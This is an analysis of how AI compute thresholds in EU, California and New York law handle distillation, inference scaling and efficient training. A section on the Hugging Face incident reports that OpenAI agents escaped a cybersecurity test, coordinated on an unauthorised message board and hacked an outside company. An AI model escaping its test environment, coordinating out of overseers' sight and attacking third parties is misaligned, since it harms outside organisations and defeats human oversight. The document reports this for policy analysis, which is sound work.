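Erben and colleagues do count the compute for running a teacher that supplies probabilities, because they consider these specific to the student. But a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so a developer could store them and use them to train several students that share a vocabulary. Under Erben and colleagues' own test, this compute should count only if the teacher is responding to the student's current outputs.

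*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats leaving out the compute used to train teacher models as a loophole. Casper and his co-authors would count that compute unless the teacher model is freely available. They report that a draft of the Commission's guidelines supported counting it, but the final version does not.

Counting the teacher's training compute makes sense for a student like DistilBERT, which acquired nearly all its teacher's abilities. But a model that saw only a few thousand of the teacher's answers among trillions of other tokens would be assigned the same 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the student in the example, which is absurd. A law could count the teacher only when its outputs exceed a set share of the student's training data. Any such share would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and a small amount of data can still transfer a dangerous skill.

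The distillation provision that New York later removed from its RAISE Act covered a student model because of which model taught it, which avoided the need to add up compute. But under the New York State Senate's text of the bill, the teacher had to meet the compute and cost tests itself, so a student of a student was not covered. The student's own compute had to cost at least $5 million, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 2024 prices, while training the student in the example would cost only about $1.3 million. The bill also defined distillation as supervised learning only, which would probably have excluded reinforcement learning with a frontier model as the grader.

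### Whether distilled models escape oversight

A student below the threshold is not subject to the stricter duties, but its teacher may be. If the teacher is covered and one company sells both models in the EU, the company must evaluate the teacher for systemic risk and protect its weights. Since a student gets many of its abilities from its teacher, those evaluations also give some warning about the student.

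Safety tests of the teacher model don't show whether the student is safe to release. Anthropic expects models distilled without permission to lose the original safeguards, which is plausible because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals. The same could happen when a company distils its own model, though the company can then add safety training. The developer might also publish the student's weights while keeping the teacher's weights secret.

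A teacher model is harder to regulate if it has not been released. Meta released its smaller Llama 4 models while their teacher, Behemoth, was still in training. The EU has not settled when its rules cover a model that stays inside a company, and the US states' laws would apply to such a teacher only if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The largest gap in oversight is for student models trained on the answers of another company's model. The teacher's owner can ban suspicious accounts, but its legal duties don't extend to the company that copied the answers. A spending trigger might miss that company too, because distillation saves money. MiniMax's $141 million of R&D compute over a year was far below the $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A regulator would have to test the student to find out what it had learned, and in the EU the Commission could then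 designate it as a model with systemic risk.

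## Whether compute spent when a model runs can replace training compute

A developer can get better answers by training a stronger model or using more compute each time a model runs. Up to a point, one can replace the other. In a 2026 comparison, models needed about 14 times as many tokens to match models trained with ten times the compute. The benefit of extra tokens eventually levels off, though much later on tasks where a program can check the answers.

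### Ways to use more compute on one task

The simplest way to use more compute when a model runs is to let it reason for longer before it answers. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 20 times as much compute as writing 1,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, suggests that extra inference helps most with tasks that people solve by thinking methodically for a long time. It does little for a question about a fact the model never learned.

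A model can also make many attempts at the same problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 99% chance that 5,000 attempts will include a correct solution. Someone still has to find that solution, which is easy when a program can run the code or verify a formal proof. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will pass about ten wrong answers for every right one, and more attempts won't improve that ratio. Without a checker, a developer can take the model's most common answer, which works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

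In a tree search, a program tries several next steps, scores each result and explores the promising ones further. This suits board games, which have few legal moves and a clear winner. A language model has far more possible next steps, and an unfinished argument is hard to score. Raschka points out in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* that DeepSeek listed tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts" when describing its work on R1.

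Finally, a developer can run many copies of a model as a team of agents that try different approaches, exchange results and use tools. Tools can improve results without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without.

### The exchange rate

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Epoch AI's Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra inference compute it would take to replace training compute. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each technique could cut training compute by about a factor of ten while raising inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For example, matching DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode with a tenth of the training compute would have taken about 30 times as much inference compute.

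They thought the trade could go much further on tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does no harm. A developer might then use a million times as much inference compute to make do with a thousandth of the training compute. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but they listed hacking as a likely example. That is awkward for regulators, because hacking is one of the abilities that safety rules are meant to catch.

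Ord's rule of thumb for tasks in general amounts to:

**effective training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7**

Under this rule, using ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as using five times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need 27 times its normal inference compute to perform like a 10²⁵ FLOP model, and about 720 times to perform like a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

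The newest measurements are in the August 2026 MIRI analysis, which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote as a fellow there and which represents only his own views. Models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens to score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although the analysis reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25. Both figures fit the 2023 estimates.

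Tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute because each token takes fewer operations on a smaller model. If developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take 4.5 times as much compute, so inference compute would be a better substitute for training compute than it appears from the token counts. The ten best models compared in each band also differ in age and training methods, as well as compute.

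Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference compute can therefore widen the gap between a small model and a large one, especially on hard tasks.

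### Whether a small model could escape the thresholds

Ord warned in an essay for Forethought that extra inference at deployment could stop regulation based on training compute from working. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below every current threshold for extra duties, performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute.

Whether this saves money depends on how many answers somebody wants. Suppose the small model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, one answer takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That would cost about $1.40 at the 2024 price of training compute, or $14 if the chips ran at a tenth of the utilisation. Training the 10²⁷ FLOP model would cost about $700 million. The small model would use more compute than that training run only after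 roughly 500 million answers.

A company with millions of customers would therefore do better to train the large model. Someone who wanted a few hundred answers about building a weapon would do far better with the small model, if it could make use of that much inference.

The MIRI analysis suggests that compute spent when a model runs usually can't replace training compute. Returns diminished among models from every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise limits the tradeoff between the two kinds of compute to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude. Ord's evidence for a wider range was that o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a reasoning test. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how far compute at run time could usefully be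 increased for either one with its training held fixed.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference at deployment does not completely undermine training-compute thresholds, because the best performance still requires a lot of training. This holds for single runs at a benchmark, but he did not study making repeated attempts and selecting among the results, the method from which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings. On some benchmarks, newer models also kept improving up to larger token budgets than older ones did.

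By October 2025, Ord had softened the claim. He writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that inference "complicates" the thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds.

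This defence works for a law meant to identify the leading models, but less well for one meant to keep every model below a fixed level of danger. The international agreement that MIRI's governance team proposes, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, is of the second kind. If extra inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, such a limit has to be ten times lower to give the same protection.

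### When search produces the training data

Ord's other concern is that developers will use inference to make training data for the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how this can work. It began with a network with random parameters. Given a Go position, the network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A tree search called the network thousands of times to look ahead and found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, which made the next round of searching stronger. Choosing a move by search took about 540 times as much compute as learning from it, according to the figures given earlier from Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre.

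Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the trained network alone had roughly professional strength, but it still needed search to play its best. Given the gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula predicts that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

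A language model could follow the same cycle. It would reason at length, the developer would train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and the process would repeat with the new model. Suppose the first model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and the developer trains the new model on one correct answer of 500 tokens. If the models are the same size, generating the attempts takes about 107 times as much compute as training on the answer.

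Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. The gains might soon level off, each round might need a larger model, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In October 2025, Ord added that no laboratory was known to have used the method successfully on a language model, which he took as evidence against it.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this a harder problem for thresholds than inference at deployment, though his evidence is indirect. He estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes good training data much cheaper to generate. Other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000. He also finds that developers build smaller models than recommended in the DeepMind scaling study and train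 them on more text, which makes them cheap to run. But any company with many customers has a reason to do that, so it is weak evidence that developers are repeating the cycle.

The EU's count would cover much of this compute, and the US states' count would cover less. The EU's duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. Ord worries that before then, a model can exceed the threshold and improve through many rounds inside the company.

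### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes inference on a very large scale. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result 88 hours after the effort began. Its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent.

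Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check the result. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and verify it.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. Few universities could pay that for one problem, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, or $6.5 million about every 90 minutes.

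The effort used little compute compared with a large training run. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it has 1 trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens would take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 3% of the EU threshold. Reading messages and web pages would add to this, perhaps several times over. A regulator who added this compute to the model's training total would still learn almost nothing about what the agents had done with it.

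The result also doesn't show what inference can achieve by itself. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and was still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Staff moved agents from other problems to this one, passed useful ideas between groups, and gave the agents a solution to a related problem that nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Scientific American reports that the approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. To isolate the effect of inference, OpenAI would have had to give the same model and guidance to a much smaller group of agents.

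### One model, two test setups

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, show how easily the effect of other factors can be mistaken for the effect of compute. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and reached 100% only in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that its models train and normally run this way, so discarding the reasoning made it harder for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to learn during a game.

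ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
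| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted setup gave higher scores for less money at every level. On games that the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. The higher scores therefore come from the setup, not from extra compute. Even within the standard setup, maximum reasoning effort cost less than no reasoning. A safety test that recorded only the inference budget could miss most of what the model can do.

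### Testing with large budgets

Ord recommends that safety tests assume a large inference budget, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference. He also considers a two-part threshold, covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and models above about 10²⁴ whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Since developers now routinely train models to reason, the lower figure would apply to most new models, and the rule would be close to a single threshold of 10²⁴.

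Counting deployment compute toward the threshold would be worse because, as Ord's original essay points out, whether the law applies would then depend on how somebody uses a model as well as on the model itself.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to a model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. R1 is good evidence that a model below the EU threshold can be very capable, but weaker evidence that inference compute can replace training compute, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute.

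A limit on each call also fails to catch the total compute used by a team of agents. Caparelli Piochi recognises that one task can involve hundreds of calls and that tests of single calls miss what agents do together. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, which might fit within an ordinary budget per call. Their total use was large because many agents ran for a long time, so a declaration would have to cover the whole task.

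Evaluators can't spend $6.5 million to test at that scale for every dangerous task and every new model. For repeated attempts, an evaluator who measures a success rate of one in 1,000 can use a formula to calculate what 10,000 attempts would achieve. No such formula exists for agents that build on each other's work. Evaluators could test teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and extend the trend, but if all three teams failed a task, there would be no trend to extend.

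Cost keeps most people from using inference on this scale, though that limit is loosening. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A leading developer can already afford to run thousands of agents before it releases the model. Developers of open-weight models can't control how much inference others use, so Caparelli Piochi proposes that they publish the information with the model instead.

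To address companies' internal use of their models, Ord wants them to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. A regulator could also require a report whenever a developer uses more than a set amount of inference on one project. The limit would have to apply to each project, because ordinary customer traffic would soon exceed any useful limit on a developer's total inference. For example, a model with 1 trillion active parameters uses 10²³ FLOP to generate 50 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, the same order of magnitude as the Navier–Stokes effort.

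Such reports would also have to come quickly. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026, set the agents to work on 1 September and had the proof on 5 September. The US state laws require large developers to summarize risk from internal use about every three months, so a regulator could learn of a project like this long after it finished.

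## Whether compute thresholds still catch the most capable models

The US states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some of the strongest recent models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家, some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

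In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The gap they expected differs from Anthropic's case, because Anthropic is neither small nor behind the frontier.

Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53, because a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP would make it a frontier developer. However, the act requires safety frameworks and release reports only for frontier models, so a company could release a very strong model below the threshold without reporting on it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a rival with equally efficient methods might not.

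McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. The limit he stated includes post-training and reinforcement learning, but he did not otherwise explain how Anthropic counts compute. Readers therefore can't tell how much additional compute went into synthetic data, teacher models and experiments.

Counting synthetic data alone would probably push few models over a compute threshold. Even for phi-4, a relatively extreme case, it added only about a quarter to the compute. An increase of that size would put a Claude model over 10²⁶ FLOP only if its total was already above 8 × 10²⁵. Generating the data with a large teacher model could add much more.

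McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs hardly grow. Better algorithms are a plausible explanation for low compute totals, but the totals don't prove it, because a developer that relied more heavily on large teacher models would also report low totals for its students.

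### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law

Citing a recent California review, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

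California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) covered his remarks in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the news site Mission Local.

Snow's "threshold" could refer to the severity of the incident rather than the models' training compute. Developers generally have to report a loss of control if it leads to injury or damage, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The attack compromised computer systems but apparently injured nobody. The research institute LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the state laws required a report, since each defines a critical safety incident differently. The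 New York and Illinois laws had also not yet taken effect.

SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a frontier model and is serious enough. OpenAI keeps its training compute secret, so outsiders can't check whether its models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If they didn't, no report was required, however serious the attack was. If they did, the attack must have fallen outside the law's definition of an incident. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered the models, but the state might still have received no report.

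OpenAI has asked California to change its incident rules so that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). These incidents would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but the change would help only if the models involved also met the compute threshold.

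### What California's review recommends

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the review in September 2026. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states as background that AI agents had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including the law and AI researcher Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson.

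The review came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
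- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Standards for all AI companies would go much further than moving the threshold, because they would apply regardless of compute. But it would make little sense to require independent testing at every stage from a company that fine-tunes a small model for dentists, so legislators would probably still need to use size or capability to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Testing during training also requires the state to know about a run before it ends, which is easier if developers have to report their planned compute.

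The proposed power over recursive self-improvement is directly relevant to McCandlish's concern about AI systems finding better algorithms, because it would regulate the research process. But the definition could be too narrow, because a company could argue that its research has human input if people approve each design, even when AI does nearly all the work.

These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California's Department of Technology is due to advise on the definition of a frontier model that month.

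Changing the compute threshold in California's SB 53 would take an act of the legislature. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU threshold itself.

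### Raising or lowering the threshold

In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic wants American law to lower its threshold instead. When it supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues wanted to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advised against using the threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. They warned that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

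Their advice would have worked badly for the 2026 Claude models. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10²⁶, most of those models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, unless compute that McCandlish left out put them above it. The Commission could still have designated them individually.

Current counts of models above either threshold are unreliable because they rest largely on outsiders' estimates. If outsiders overestimate Claude's compute, as McCandlish says, they may also be counting too many models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasts that assume continued growth in training compute have the same weakness. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. If other leading developers follow Anthropic and improve their models without larger training runs, the range for 10²⁶ will be too high.

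Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest known training run. They forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run, which is close to the number Erben and colleagues wanted to cover. But if the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, this threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP and would miss most of the 2026 Claude models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because he thinks it would burden smaller companies. He made the argument on 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP.

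Past growth makes 10²⁷ FLOP a reasonable guess for the training compute of a leading model in 2026. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had grown fourfold every year since, a leading model in 2026 would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Some models may well have reached that level. But most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap between strong models and the proposed threshold is much smaller than Sacks suggests.

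His concern about smaller companies is more persuasive. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs only a few million dollars, so many start-ups can afford one. How much a lower threshold would burden them depends on how legislators write the change. Start-ups would be exempt if legislators lowered the threshold only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If legislators instead changed the definition of a frontier model for everyone, small developers would also have to publish release reports and report critical incidents.

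Those duties are fairly light, but the testing that California's review recommends would cost more. OpenAI says strengthening security during its own training and evaluation took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, points out large companies can absorb such costs more easily than their competitors.

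Anthropic could therefore gain from stricter rules even if it had to follow them itself. McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. He admits he can't see other developers' figures. If he is right, the current threshold imposes duties on less efficient rivals for models that may be weaker than Claude.

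*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the choice of which companies to cover will help shape how California manages AI risks for years. It explains that SB 53 aims to give the government better evidence for future policy. For that purpose, missing the strongest models is worse than collecting a few extra reports on weak ones.

### Three causes of a miss

A law can miss a highly capable model for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy: its threshold is too high, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed, or it leaves out much of the compute that went into the model.

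Suppose three models are equally capable and each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in its final run. The first developer used ordinary methods, the second used much better algorithms, and the third distilled its model from a large teacher. Suppose also that developers normally use four times as much compute on everything else as on the final run. At that ratio, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on all compute is equivalent to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on the final run.

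| Model | Final run (FLOP) | All compute (FLOP) | Final run above 10²⁶? | Final run above 10²⁵? | All compute above 5 × 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | No |
| Better algorithms | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No | No |
| Distilled from a large teacher | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |

Lowering the threshold catches a model built with ordinary methods, and counting compute spent outside the final training run catches a distilled one. Neither change catches a model that needs less compute because it uses better algorithms.

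Counting compute outside the final training run does little to help thresholds catch capable models as algorithms improve. Experiments mostly train smaller models, and a more efficient training method can reduce the compute they need as well as the compute for the final run. A developer might use the savings to run more experiments, which would keep its total high, but it doesn't have to.

The wider count would include the compute a developer used in experiments to discover a better algorithm. If those experiments took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer's next model would exceed the threshold. But a competitor that learned the method from a paper or a new employee could build an equally capable model without repeating the experiments. Some discoveries, including about half of those in Barnett's catalogue, could also be made with little compute.

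A law could keep the threshold at 10²⁶ but also count compute spent outside the final training run. That would catch both the model built with ordinary methods and the distilled one, but only because it has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold fivefold. The model with better algorithms would still fall below the threshold, at 4 × 10²⁵.

Lowering the threshold far enough would catch that model too, but might not work for long. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and drop below 10²⁵ soon after. Each reduction in the threshold would also cover more weak models from less efficient developers. Testing what models can do, or regulating developers by their spending, would avoid this problem, though both have the drawbacks described earlier. McCandlish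 wants rules to take account of models' capabilities and of how much AI speeds up research.

A compute threshold meant to find the leading models will still catch a stronger model that a developer builds by using better algorithms with the same amount of compute. The threshold fails when a developer can reach the frontier with a smaller run, as Anthropic apparently did with some of its 2026 models.

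To find out how far better algorithms explain those low totals, a regulator could ask Anthropic to report the compute for each model's final run, synthetic data, teacher models and experiments separately. If a model had a small final run but a very large teacher, including the teacher's compute could have put the model over the threshold. If all the figures were small, better algorithms would be the more likely explanation, and counting more compute would not have helped.
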